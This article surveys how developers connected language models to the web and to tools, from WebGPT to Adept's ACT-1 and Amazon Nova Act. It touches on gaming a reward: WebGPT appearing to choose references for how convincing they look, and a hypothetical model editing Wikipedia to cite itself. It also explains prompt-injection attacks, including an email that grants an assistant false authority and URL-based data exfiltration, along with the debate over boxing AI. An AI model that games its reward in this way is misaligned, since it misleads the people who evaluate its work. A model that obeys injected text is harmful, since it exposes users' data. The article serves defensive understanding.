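# Language models with internet access and the ability to act: what developers have connected, and how readily

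## What it means to connect a language model to the internet

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, so on its own it cannot look up a train time, send an email or delete a file. Since 2021, the companies that develop these models have connected them to search engines, web browsers, programs that run code, and users' email, calendar and payment accounts. The history runs from 2021, when OpenAI trained a model called WebGPT to browse the web for answers, to October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each withdrew live internet access from part of their internal work. Some people who thought about advanced AI before 2021 had assumed that its builders would never put it online.

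### From text to action

Engineers connect a language model to the internet through tool use, also called function calling. The model writes a structured request, and software outside the model carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, its guide for programmers, that "the model never runs anything on its own."

Suppose someone asks an assistant to "book a table for four at Lucia's on Thursday at half past seven." The application, which is the ordinary program surrounding the model, sends the model that request along with a list of two tools, find_tables and book_table. Each entry in the list gives the tool's name, a plain description and the fields it needs. When a tool fits the task, the model can reply with a short block of labelled fields instead of a sentence (tool: find_tables; restaurant: Lucia's; day: Thursday; party: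 4). This block is text like any other model output, and no request reaches the restaurant unless the application acts on it.

The application reads the block, queries the restaurant's booking page and gets back two free slots, 19:00 and 20:15. It then sends the model the user's sentence, the tool list, the model's earlier request and this result. The model generates a message to the user that 19:30 is full, with 20:15 as an alternative. When the user agrees, the model generates a second block, this one for book_table. The application submits the restaurant's form and passes back a confirmation number, and the model generates a message confirming the booking. In total, the model ran four times, producing a piece of text each time, and the application sent both requests to the restaurant.

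Anthropic's system labels each reply with the reason the model stopped writing, and the application continues the loop as long as that reason is a tool request. An agent is a model that runs in such a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until it finishes the task or something stops it. An agent could search ten restaurants, compare them and book one without further input from the user. Some agents don't need a booking tool to do this. In computer use, the application sends the model images of a screen and the model replies with clicks and keystrokes, which gives it access to any website a person can operate.

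The request format does not distinguish harmless tools from dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for its models, gives as examples getting today's weather, looking up a customer's account details and issuing a refund for a lost order. The model receives each of these tools as a name and some fields. The application controls which tools are offered and what code runs under each name, and therefore whether a request can look up the weather or pay out money. By default, OpenAI lets the model choose which tools to use, but the application can limit it to some of them or turn tools off entirely.

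Whoever runs the code therefore sets the limits. Anthropic runs the code for web search, page fetching and the hosted version of code execution on its own servers, and caps how many times the loop can repeat before it pauses. For most other tools, the code is run by the deployer, the company or person who puts a model to work and decides what it can reach. According to Anthropic, tools that deployers write for themselves make up the vast majority of tool-use traffic. So even if a developer, the company that built the model, is careful in its own products, deployers can still connect the model to nearly anything.

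### Levels of access

It is easy to talk about "internet access" as if a model either had it or did not. In practice it comes in degrees, which run roughly from the least to the most that a mistake could cost:

1. Cached pages. The model searches a stored copy of the web. No request reaches anyone else's server, so Lucia's would not know that anybody had looked, and the opening hours might be last year's.
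2. Live pages, read-only. Requests go out over the real internet to other people's servers. The model can find out which tables are free tonight but cannot take one.
3. Code execution. The model writes a program and the application runs it. How much this adds depends on the machine. On a computer with no network connection, the code can reach less than a live search can. With an open connection, it can send any request that a browser can, including the kinds lower down this list.
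4. Forms and messages. The model can book the table or write to the restaurant, and somebody else's records change as a result.
5. The user's logged-in accounts. The agent can act under the user's name, read the inbox and pay with the stored card. Private information comes within its reach, which gives an attacker something to steal.
6. Unattended operation. The agent works for hours, or wakes on a schedule, with nobody watching. This adds no new reach. It removes the person who might have caught a mistake at any of the other levels.

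A language model has read access if it can fetch information from cached or live pages, and write access if it can change something outside itself, such as by submitting a form or sending a message. The distinction matters a great deal for safety, but it is less clear on the web than the terms suggest.

### Why fetching a page is safer than submitting a form

Browsers and servers exchange messages under a set of rules called HTTP. Every request includes a method, a word that indicates the request's purpose. GET requests a copy of a page, and POST requests that the server process data enclosed with the request, such as the fields of a form or a message for a bulletin board. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022), classes GET but not POST as "safe", meaning that the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server. In the restaurant example,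 find_tables would normally send a GET request and book_table a POST request, so an application that allowed only GET requests would come fairly close to read-only access.

The standard, RFC 9110, makes this distinction so that automated programs can fetch pages without the risk of causing harm, and so that software can constrain unsafe methods when it handles untrusted content. Fielding and colleagues had browsers and search-engine crawlers in mind, but their reasoning fits agents well. They also recommend that software make users aware of an unsafe action before requesting it.

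A GET can still have effects. Most servers log each one, and a GET that follows an advertisement often charges the advertiser's account. Some sites also use addresses that contain a command, such as one ending in "do=delete". The standard requires the site's owner to disable such commands for GET requests, and warns that a program that visits every link it finds can otherwise trigger them. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, points out that the server software cannot enforce this requirement, so an agent restricted to GET relies on each site's owner to have followed it. The restriction also blocks some harmless requests, because some sites use POST for plain lookups to keep sensitive search terms out of the address.

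A web address can itself leak private information, because a request delivers the address to whoever owns the server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack in which someone tricks a model into requesting an address on the attacker's server with private information, such as the user's email address, added to the end. The attacker then reads it in the server's log. The user may notice nothing, because the request can happen in the background, as when an application loads an image. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023) that ChatGPT had this vulnerability for a long time. An attacker could have the model encode data from the conversation into the address of an image, and displaying the image sent the data to the attacker. OpenAI's first fix was to check each image before displaying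 it.

By January 2026 OpenAI had a more general rule. Its agents fetch an address automatically only if a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address on the public web. An address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, either the agent tries a different site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites alone insufficient, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor to an untrusted one. The rule protects against leaks through the address, but OpenAI acknowledges that it does not guarantee anything about the content of the page. A model limited to a cached copy of the web avoids this leak more simply, because its requests never reach the attacker's server.

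### Prompt injection, sandboxes and approval prompts

The content a tool returns can do damage because it enters the same conversation as the user's request, and both are text. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that a model reads and wrongly treats as instructions. If the page for Lucia's contained an instruction for AI assistants to send the guest's phone number to some other address, a model might use its tools to do so.

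Early prompt injection attacks were simple. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker could put direct commands in a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow them. Newer attacks look more like scams. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 email that poses as a colleague's follow-up about a company restructuring. Its ordinary action items are mixed with a line giving the reader's assistant full authorization to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". Outside security researchers reported the attack, and in testing it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about new employees. That is a poor result for a task an office worker might set every week, but it comes from one email against one system, so it doesn't establish a general rate. OpenAI says that most attacks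 it knows of fail because the model refuses.

Some vendors sell filters that inspect incoming text for attacks. OpenAI thinks these filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so a sensible employer caps the refunds. OpenAI also borrows a scheme from security engineering, in which an attack needs a source (a way to put text in front of the model) and a sink (a capability that does harm in the wrong circumstances). Access to the open web is a source. A mailbox is both a source and a sink, because strangers can write to it and the agent can send from it. Combining types of access can therefore create a weakness that neither has alone, as when an agent reads strangers' web pages and also has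 access to its user's accounts.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program's effects, including its network traffic, within set limits. A deployer might run the model's code on a temporary machine that can reach only one website. This limit is useful because it does not depend on the model's judgement. If the sandbox works as intended, even a thoroughly deceived model cannot send data to a server that the machine cannot contact.

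An approval prompt asks a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. In the restaurant example, the application could stop at the book_table request and show the user the date, time and party size with a button to confirm. How well this works depends on how carefully the person reads the prompt. OpenAI worries that frequent warnings and false alarms teach people to click through without thinking. A developer can ask less often to keep people's attention, but must then trust the model or the sandbox with the actions nobody confirms.

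### The AI in a box

These measures are all partial. An older and much more complete approach, called boxing, keeps an AI system cut off from the world except through narrow, supervised channels. dw2blog's *The leakproof singularity* (2009) reported a talk that year in which the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a version of it. Researchers would create AI inside simulated worlds, allow no way out and no outside input, and go slowly. People would observe the simulation, but the systems inside must not be able to discern the observers' reactions, in case the systems learned how to talk their way out. Chalmers later described a perfect seal as unattainable, but he still favoured isolating early systems and giving them access once people had examined them.

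We know of the prediction that developers would follow this recommendation mainly from its opponents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall sceptics some fifteen years earlier who insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI much freedom of action. The sceptics themselves might have put it more carefully.

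Yudkowsky and Soares's standard reply was that it is easy to prevent an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in concrete and letting nobody near them. Such a system is "safe, but useless", because it cannot, for example, cure a disease without affecting the world. Any channel that lets the benefits out can also let harm out, even if the channel is a single person. If the AI may speak only to "Alice", and she follows instructions she does not understand to build technology that no human could have designed, then the AI is acting on the world through her. Yudkowsky adds that he once played a boxed AI in a private chat and persuaded the other player, who had $20 at stake, to let him out. This is only an anecdote about two people, but it does count against the claim that a human gatekeeper is obviously secure.

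The reply succeeds against a box with no openings, because a useful system needs some access. But it does not establish how much, and an unattended agent with a stored credit card has far more access than buried computers do. A model with only cached pages can answer questions, summarise research and recommend a restaurant, all of which people will pay for. Alice's predicament also depends on her being unable to check what she receives. That is true of the design of an unprecedented machine, but she can check "table for four, Thursday, 20:15" in two seconds. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, where their point about Alice is strongest. For the products that developers have released since 2021, a narrower channel often does improve safety with a tolerable loss of convenience. This may not remain true as models improve, and people already disagreed in 2022 over whether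 to keep weak models like WebGPT offline for the sake of the precedent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that "Labs are making every effort to hook their AIs to the internet," because an AI that can read email and browse earns more money, and because a company that held back would lose ground to a more reckless one. They add that the limits developers place on code are regularly broken, and cite a study that found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed an outsider to run code remotely, in 11 software frameworks built around language models. Those flaws are in the surrounding software, so they are evidence of how well sandboxes hold but little evidence of how eagerly developers connect their models. Yudkowsky and Soares were too generous to developers in writing that AIs have no internet access during training. OpenAI had enough of it in frontier training to announce its removal in October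 2026.

### Five questions

"Every effort" is a strong phrase, and readers can check it against what developers did. The same five questions apply to each product or decision that follows. What access did the developer give, on the scale from cached pages to unattended operation? Who received it? Developers often start with a small group and add more people as evidence about safety accumulates, which is called staged release. Which limits applied at launch, such as sandboxes, approval prompts, blocked sites or forbidden tasks? What reason did the developer state? The stated reason may not be the real motive, but readers can compare it with the limits. What changed afterwards? A limit is weaker evidence of caution if the developer drops it within weeks than if it survives commercial pressure, and a developer can also withdraw access.

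## WebGPT (2021): a language model trained to browse the web

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, that could search the web and read pages before answering a question. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe in *WebGPT* how they built it at OpenAI and what they thought could go wrong. The model had only modest, read-only access to live pages, but it had that access during training as well as afterwards, and people later argued about allowing it during training.

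In its announcement, OpenAI gave accuracy as the reason for the project. GPT-3 tended to make things up when a question needed obscure knowledge, whereas a model with a browser could look up the answer and collect references for a person to check. Jacob Hilton, one of the project's four leaders, also had a longer-term reason. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), he presented WebGPT as an early attempt at models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods", and hoped that such work would be practice for making much more capable systems safe.

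### The text browser

GPT-3 handles only text, so the researchers built it a browser made of text. At each step a program showed the model a written summary containing the question, its past actions and the part of the current page it had scrolled to. The model then had to reply with one of these commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
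| Clicked on link | Opens a link on the current page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some given text occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up | Moves one to three steps through the page |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts writing |
| End: Nonsense, or End: Controversial | Stops without answering |

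Anything else the model wrote used up a turn and did nothing. The summary was the model's only memory between steps. Browsing stopped when the model issued an End command, reached a maximum number of actions (100 in the evaluations), or had gathered as much quoted text as the program allowed. If the model had saved at least one quotation, it then received the question and its quotations and used them to write an answer.

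One test question was why people decided that certain words were "bad". The model saved five passages, three of them from one Vermont Public Radio page, and cited two of the five in a short answer about taboo subjects and strong emotions.

The researchers removed links to Reddit and Quora and hid any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or the reference answer, to stop the model from copying an existing answer. Protecting the outside world from the model depended on keeping its list of commands short, not on these measures.

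### Demonstrations, comparisons and best-of-n

GPT-3's training data did not include these commands, so people had to demonstrate how to browse. Contractors used a graphical version of the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, nearly all from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to predict the command the person issued at each step, a method called behaviour cloning.

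A model trained only to imitate people is unlikely to become much better than they are, so the researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons. In each one, a contractor read two answers to the same question, with their references, and chose the better one or called a tie. Contractors judged whether the references supported each claim instead of researching the facts themselves. This is quicker and less subjective, but it rewards references that look convincing whether or not they are fair.

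From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer with its references and gives the answer a score. They set the scale so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one, and if one answer scores a point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.

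The researchers tried two ways of using these scores. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions, and training adjusts it towards answers that score well. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the behaviour-cloned model, since a model trained this way can learn to score well without giving better answers. Best-of-n sampling is simpler. The model answers the same question n times, browsing afresh each time, and the answer the reward model scores highest is used. This requires no further training but a lot of browsing. With n at 64 and a limit of 100 actions per attempt, one answer could take up to 6,400 actions.

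Best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the behaviour-cloned model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-n benefits from trying many websites and judging the results with hindsight. Combining the methods added little, so they left reinforcement learning out of the models they put forward for evaluation.

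### How well it worked in 2021

Raters preferred answers from the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-64 sampling, to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, counting ties as half a preference. The researchers also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It answered truthfully 75% of the time, and both truthfully and informatively 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it said that you might cut yourself, while GPT-3 with one of its prompts said that you would have seven years of bad luck. But it answered another question falsely, saying that wishes come true by the power of thought.

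These results were good for 2021 and are now of historical interest. Even then, 56% was a narrow win, and two contractors judging the same pair of answers agreed only 73% of the time. The paper gives less weight to the Reddit figure because its raters saw no references, WebGPT's style differed noticeably from Reddit's, and many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort replies.

The WebGPT paper says that live web access let the model give up-to-date answers, but its tests barely measured this. In the Reddit comparison, raters were instructed to accept any answer that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current president. The rule was fair to old Reddit posts, but it removed most of the advantage of fresh information.

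A trivia test in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. GPT-3 fine-tuned (trained further) on a few hundred of the questions got 58.7% right, and 69.5% when it could also read WebGPT's answers, so browsing helped. But the two versions of UnitedQA, an existing system that searched only a fixed collection of documents, scored 68.9% and 70.5% with far less computing power. The comparison is rough, because UnitedQA had trained on many more trivia questions and old trivia hardly requires the current web, but it suggests that a stored collection of documents could have provided much of the benefit for questions of this kind.

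### What the authors said about the risk

Nakano and colleagues discuss the risks of live web access in a short section. Their example is a model that edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source and then cites it. The model could learn this without a human demonstration, because if it happened to try it during reinforcement learning, the higher score would probably reinforce it. There was already some sign of this incentive, since they suspected the model of choosing references that contractors would find convincing over ones that reflected the evidence fairly.

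WebGPT's developers considered the risk from the model "very low" for two reasons. First, its commands were limited. It could send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but it could not fill in forms, so it could not edit Wikipedia directly. Following a link normally sends only a GET request, though OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that even this can have side effects. Second, the model was weak. A capable enough system might find a way to turn its limited access into more (they cite Max Harms's science-fiction novel *Crystal Society*), but they thought WebGPT was far below that level.

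Both reasons seem right for this model. WebGPT also had no access to users' accounts, so it had little to leak. The WebGPT paper does not discuss prompt injection, a term that only came into use in 2022. A hostile page could presumably have misled the model, but the likely harm was a bad answer.

The WebGPT paper argued that as capabilities increase, "so should the burden of proof of safety" for giving models web access, "even at train time". It suggested tripwire tests, which are situations set up to detect early on whether a model exploits its access. The principle is sensible, but the paper did not say how capable a model would have to be before the standard rose, what would count as proof, or who would judge it. A later team at OpenAI could therefore connect a much stronger model to the web and reasonably claim to have met the burden.

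Few people used WebGPT, which OpenAI called a prototype. The researchers published sample answers and a dataset of 19,578 comparisons. Some people tried the model and wrote questions for it, but the risk discussion is about an experiment more than a product.

### The argument on LessWrong

The best-known criticism of WebGPT came in 2022 and began as a disagreement over whether to call it alignment research. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton (2022) responded to the charge that OpenAI was not working on how to align models too capable for people to supervise. He listed WebGPT among the company's recent alignment research, along with InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions.

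Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about advanced AI, disputed this in the comments on Hilton's post. He described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet", which he thought was about the worst direction AI could take in terms of immediate risk. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, defended the project. He had some stake in it, since the paper thanks him and Beth Barnes for suggesting it. He said he had talked to the team about these risks early on and had thought the case for going ahead was overwhelming.

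Habryka's description fits the project better than it fits the finished model. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on the live web, with 256 browsing environments in parallel, but their final models did not use it. His underlying worry was about training an AI in a setting that strongly rewards agency, makes supervision hard and leaves many permanent side effects. Unlike an ordinary training environment, the live web does not reset, so some of the errors a model makes while learning there by trial and error have lasting effects.

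These three problems applied only partly to WebGPT. The browser recorded every step, so a researcher could inspect a whole session, though the contractors who compared answers judged the final text and its references. Searching and clicking had slight side effects, and planning a search over 100 steps involved a little agency. All three problems get worse as models gain more actions and longer tasks, which was largely Habryka's point about the direction of the research. He expected WebGPT's main effect to be that more people would follow the same direction, and said the start-up Adept seemed to be doing so.

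Hilton had already answered part of this in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, in a passage that Habryka quoted. He took the worry about letting AI "out of the box" seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that the more capable an AI is, the less access it needs to do harm, so only heavy restrictions would meaningfully improve safety, and those greatly hinder research. Working with weak models on the web could reveal problems while the stakes were low and give the organisation practice in handling them.

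Habryka replied that this amounted to admitting that access must be tightly restricted and then declining to do so because it was inconvenient. He also thought that even a partial limit might help, by making it harder for a model to learn how the outside world works or how to manipulate people. He broadly favoured such research if its purpose was to discover risky behaviour early, but he wanted strong safeguards and a clear message that it should soon stop. He thought the WebGPT work had not sent that message.

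Christiano's defence went further than Hilton's. He thought that withholding internet access was a bad way to make AI safer, because it makes a model much less useful and the developer will probably compensate by building a smarter one. He preferred "dumber models doing more useful things", since he believed that most of the catastrophic risk came from making models smarter. He also argued that an AI smart enough to be dangerous online would probably be dangerous offline too, because it would be closely involved in its developer's work. A laboratory that relied on isolation to contain a smart, unaligned system would, in his view, be in an unstable position, as a single leak could be catastrophic.

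He compared the problem to an AI holding a knife, and said people should build an AI that would not stab them when their backs were turned, or not build one at all. He agreed that it would still be wise not to hand it the knife. But he thought a rule that all knives must be plastic might make it harder to find out which systems would stab someone. He also considered web access a weak weapon compared with the other opportunities a useful AI would need.

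Habryka thought that the laboratories were planning to rely on boxes. He quoted an OpenAI post saying that models doing alignment research would not need unrestricted internet access. Another commenter could not name anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, and suggested that people there had more confidence in their alignment methods than Habryka did. The OpenAI post gives Habryka some support, but it says only that a model doesn't need unrestricted internet access, and doesn't describe a plan to contain a hostile one.

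### A harmless model and a possible bad habit

The two sides in the thread mostly agreed that WebGPT itself was not dangerous. Habryka wrote that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was not risky at its current level of capability. Christiano said he would see things differently if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought that it did, and suggested 1%, but he was counting indirect effects. He argued that the project used 4 to 5% of OpenAI's research staff, looked close to a commercial product and would improve the company's reinforcement learning in general. Christiano accepted that if they were counting such effects, his own estimate would move towards the project's share of OpenAI's work.

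The habit is a harder question, and Habryka seems to have had the stronger argument about it. Christiano's trade-off is persuasive if a developer must choose between a weaker model with a browser and a stronger one without, but over the next four years developers built far stronger models and also gave them far more access. A norm against live access in training might have been useful by the end of that period, even if it achieved nothing in 2021. Hilton acknowledged a version of this argument, in which earlier precedents matter because AI passes through a stage where it can do serious damage but cannot yet escape a sandbox. He did not find it persuasive at the time. OpenAI removed live access from its frontier training in October 2026.

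It is much less clear that WebGPT created the habit. One commenter pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with access to a search engine about six months earlier. Their system was more limited, since it wrote a query and received documents but did not choose links to follow. But a model that can look things up had obvious commercial appeal, and other companies would probably have seen it without OpenAI's example. Christiano thought the best argument against publishing WebGPT was that it was a cool thing to do with AI and might attract more people to the field.

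The benefits that WebGPT's defenders hoped for did not arrive with this model either. Christiano expected that examples of reward hacking (a model getting a high score in an unintended way) in a successor to WebGPT would teach researchers a lot while doing almost no direct harm. Nakano and colleagues report useful findings, that WebGPT quoted unreliable sources and tended to accept a question's assumptions, but they report no case of the model exploiting a side effect on the web, which it had little opportunity to do with so few commands.

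A cached copy of the web would have addressed much of what concerned both sides. The model could still have searched, read and cited pages, so the downside that worried Hilton and Christiano would have been smaller, and its mistakes in training would not have reached other people's servers. A cached copy would not have addressed Habryka's concern about rewarding agency, and the model's answers would have become outdated.

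Hilton described training models on tasks that require side effects in the real world as a "bright line" that he thought people should consider carefully before crossing. Training a model to book a table at Lucia's would cross that line, but training it to answer questions about swear words would not.

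## Adept's ACT-1 (2022): a model that clicks and types in a browser

In September 2022, a start-up called Adept released videos of its model ACT-1 adding business records, editing a spreadsheet and emailing a stranger, all through a web browser. WebGPT, from the year before, could only search and read. Adept called ACT-1 a first step towards software that can do anything a person can do at a computer.

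Adept gave two reasons for the project in its announcement, *ACT-1* (2022). It thought the clearest definition of general intelligence was the ability to do anything a human can do in front of a computer, and that training a model to use every existing piece of software was a practical way to reach it. It also expected people to stop operating computers by hand and start telling them what to do. OpenAI had connected WebGPT to the web to make its answers more accurate, but Adept's product was a model that acts on websites, so a version without write access would have had little point.

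### How ACT-1 worked

ACT-1 stands for Action Transformer. The Transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most other language models. Ashish Vaswani, one of Adept's founders, was the lead author of the paper that introduced the Transformer, according to The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input*.

Adept connected the model to a Chrome extension that gave it a custom rendering of the viewport, the part of a page visible in the window. The model then chose among the page's interface elements, such as buttons and text boxes, and clicked, typed or scrolled. It observed the page again after each action, and a single request could take many rounds. Adept meant the rendering to work across websites, so that one model could use many of them without a purpose-built connection to each. Adept did not publish what the rendering contained.

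This design removed the short, fixed list of commands that WebGPT's developers had relied on for safety. ACT-1 could use whatever controls a page offered, such as a button for booking a table or deleting an account. An extension also runs inside a browser where the user may already be logged in to email and other services. Adept did not mention any blocked sites, approval prompts or limit on the number of actions.

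### What the demonstrations required

The videos covered five tasks, and three of them needed write access:

| Task | What ACT-1 did | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| House search | Looked on Redfin, a property site, for a home in Houston for a family of four with a budget of $600,000 | Read |
| Lookup | Searched Wikipedia for something the model did not know | Read |
| Sales record | Added an entry in Salesforce, which companies use to keep track of customers | Write |
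| Spreadsheet | Created a column, then corrected its formula | Write |
| Refrigerator | Found one under $1,000 on Craigslist, a site for classified adverts, and contacted the seller through Gmail | Read, then write |

The house search most resembles what WebGPT did. A press report reposted on cur.at describes the model clicking around the site, typing a search and changing the settings until a suitable house appeared. If it had chosen badly, the user would have seen the wrong house. Adept claimed that one sentence could replace ten or more clicks in the Salesforce task, which would save more effort than the house search, but a wrong entry there could mislead colleagues who rely on the records.

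In the spreadsheet video, ACT-1 made a mistake, then fixed the column after the user typed a hint about the right formula. (Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022) identifies the program as Google Sheets, while The Decoder has Excel.) Adept presented this as a strength, calling the model "highly coachable". The correction worked because the user could see the error and presumably nobody had acted on it yet, whereas an email sent to the wrong person could not be fixed this way.

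The refrigerator task left the model open to prompt injection, because strangers write the adverts on Craigslist and the model could send messages from a personal email account. Adept did not discuss the problem.

It is hard to tell how well any of this worked. Adept acknowledged speeding up the videos to make them easier to watch, and said the model had a lot of room to get faster. The company gave no success rates and did not say how many attempts each video took, whereas Nakano and colleagues had compared WebGPT's answers with human ones. The Algorithmic Bridge's *ACT-1*, a commentary from the time, pointed out that Adept was promising to help people do things they did not know how to do, and that these users are the least able to notice the model's mistakes. Someone who had never used a spreadsheet, for example, could not have supplied the hint about the formula.

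### Three sentences about risk

Adept's announcement is about 900 words long, and a little over 90 of them, in a single paragraph near the end, deal with risk. Adept acknowledged that such systems could cause harm "if misused or misaligned with user preferences". It planned to judge its models by how well they satisfied users, using human feedback on a large scale, and to combat misuse with "machine learning techniques and careful, staged deployment".

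The predictions about the future of computing are about twice as long as the paragraph on risk that follows them, and more specific. Adept expected that today's interfaces would seem as archaic as landline phones, that only models would read manuals, and that its systems would help with drug design. The paragraph on risk gives no example of a harm, and it does not describe the stages of the deployment or the conditions for moving from one to the next.

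Human feedback is a reasonable way to find out whether a model does what its user wants, but it does less to protect everyone else. A spammer who used ACT-1 to write to every seller on Craigslist might give it good feedback. Adept left this problem to machine learning techniques that it did not describe.

Adept apparently saw no need even to argue, as the WebGPT paper had, that its model was too weak to be dangerous. A launch announcement is partly an advertisement, and it would be unfair to expect a full safety analysis in one, but the WebGPT paper fit a concrete example of harm into a short discussion.

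### The reaction on LessWrong

The person who shared the announcement on LessWrong thought it was just a cool demo, unsurprising and not much better than WebGPT. One reader thought the main difference was that ACT-1 seemed to have access to everything in the user's browser, and perhaps on their computer, which would give it far more opportunities for malicious actions. Another wanted to reopen the debate on AI boxing and ask whether people should oppose products like this. Somebody else asked whether it still made sense to specialise in designing user interfaces.

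The first two comments are compatible, because one is about what the model could do with a web page and the other is about which pages it could reach. Adept described access to the browser and not to the rest of the machine, but that is little reassurance for the many office workers who read their email and edit their documents in the browser.

Anyone who wanted to revive boxing would have had to decide which limits to ask for, since an assistant that contacts sellers needs some access. It could work in a separate browser logged in to a single service, or leave the user to press the button before anything is sent. Most of Adept's demonstrations would still have worked under either limit. On the other hand, ACT-1 looks a lot like the weak but useful models that Christiano had favoured when he defended WebGPT. If he was right about where the danger lies, a clumsy model with a browser was a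 fairly good one to learn from.

### From a demonstration to an enterprise product

Adept was well placed to turn ACT-1 into a product. AI Business counted nine founding members, several of them from Google's AI groups. David Luan, the chief executive, had run engineering at OpenAI and then led Google's large-model programme. When Adept launched publicly in April 2022, it had raised $65 million in a round led by the investment firms Greylock and Addition. Niki Parmar, another founder, told Fortune (2022) that AI research at Google was set up to improve existing products rather than create new kinds. In July, she said Adept planned to get a minimal product to customers "within months".

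It took longer than that. In March 2023 Adept reported raising another $350 million in *Announcing our Series B* (2023). FinSMEs, which covers start-up funding, reported that Adept was valued at about $1 billion and would use the money to launch its first products, so six months after the videos Adept still had no product on sale.

Adept does not seem to have published the technical post it promised in the announcement. The next research entry on its blog, in January 2023, is about training Transformers on long sequences, and no later entry up to August 2024 is about ACT-1. Adept did not announce a release of the model there either. In November 2023 it opened access to Adept Experiments, which it described as a way to explore the technology it was developing. By then it had released newer models. Persimmon-8B, a language model, came out in September 2023, and Fuyu-8B, which handles images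 as well as text and is a small version of the model behind Adept's product, followed in October.

The public never got the general browser assistant Adept had shown in its videos. By 2024 the company was selling a narrower product, automation for businesses. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the software extracted information from documents, sent emails and processed applications. In a June 2024 post quoted by MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team*, Adept wrote that it had "happy beta customers" and had put the product to work in "mission-critical production environments". Some of the tasks had dozens of steps. So a few businesses did let Adept's software act in systems that mattered to them, though Adept did not say how many.

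### Amazon and Nova Act

Adept announced in the same post that most of its leaders were leaving for Amazon. Luan went with four other founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Amazon also licensed Adept's agent technology, its models and some of its datasets on a non-exclusive basis. About 20 people stayed at Adept under a new chief executive. Adept had raised over $410 million, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024), but the company said that continuing to build its own large models would have required too much attention to fundraising.

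At Amazon, Luan led a new lab in San Francisco. Its first major release was Nova Act, a model with a toolkit for building agents that work in web browsers. In a farewell message reproduced in Mint's *Who is David Luan*, Luan later wrote that the lab had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept". Nova Act therefore builds on Adept's work, although Amazon has not said that it contains any part of ACT-1.

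Amazon released Nova Act to developers as a research preview in March 2025. In December 2025 it put the agent on general sale through AWS, its cloud computing business. AWS's *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025) advertises "fleets" of agents for repetitive work in browsers. Some consumers use Nova Act indirectly. In *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production*, Amazon says it provides the browser automation behind a web-action feature for developers in Alexa+, Amazon's voice assistant.

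Amazon, which sells AI agents, claims in *Building AI agents that actually work* that customers achieve 90% reliability on tasks such as updating a customer record, a task similar to what ACT-1 did in Salesforce. If this means that nine runs in ten succeed, a company updating 1,000 records a day would have about 100 failures to find and fix. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the agent stops when it gets stuck or instead enters false information.

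Nova Act's safeguards are more concrete than anything Adept described in 2022. An agent can pass a task to a human supervisor, and Amazon launched the service with login protection from the password manager 1Password, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon rolls out Nova Act for AI browser agents* (2025) reported. For high-risk work, such as healthcare and finance, AWS requires customers to assess the risks of their own use and add suitable human oversight and testing. This is sensible, because a hospital knows more about its records than Amazon does. But it also lets customers decide how much to supervise the agent, and those who bought it to save labour have a reason to supervise it less.

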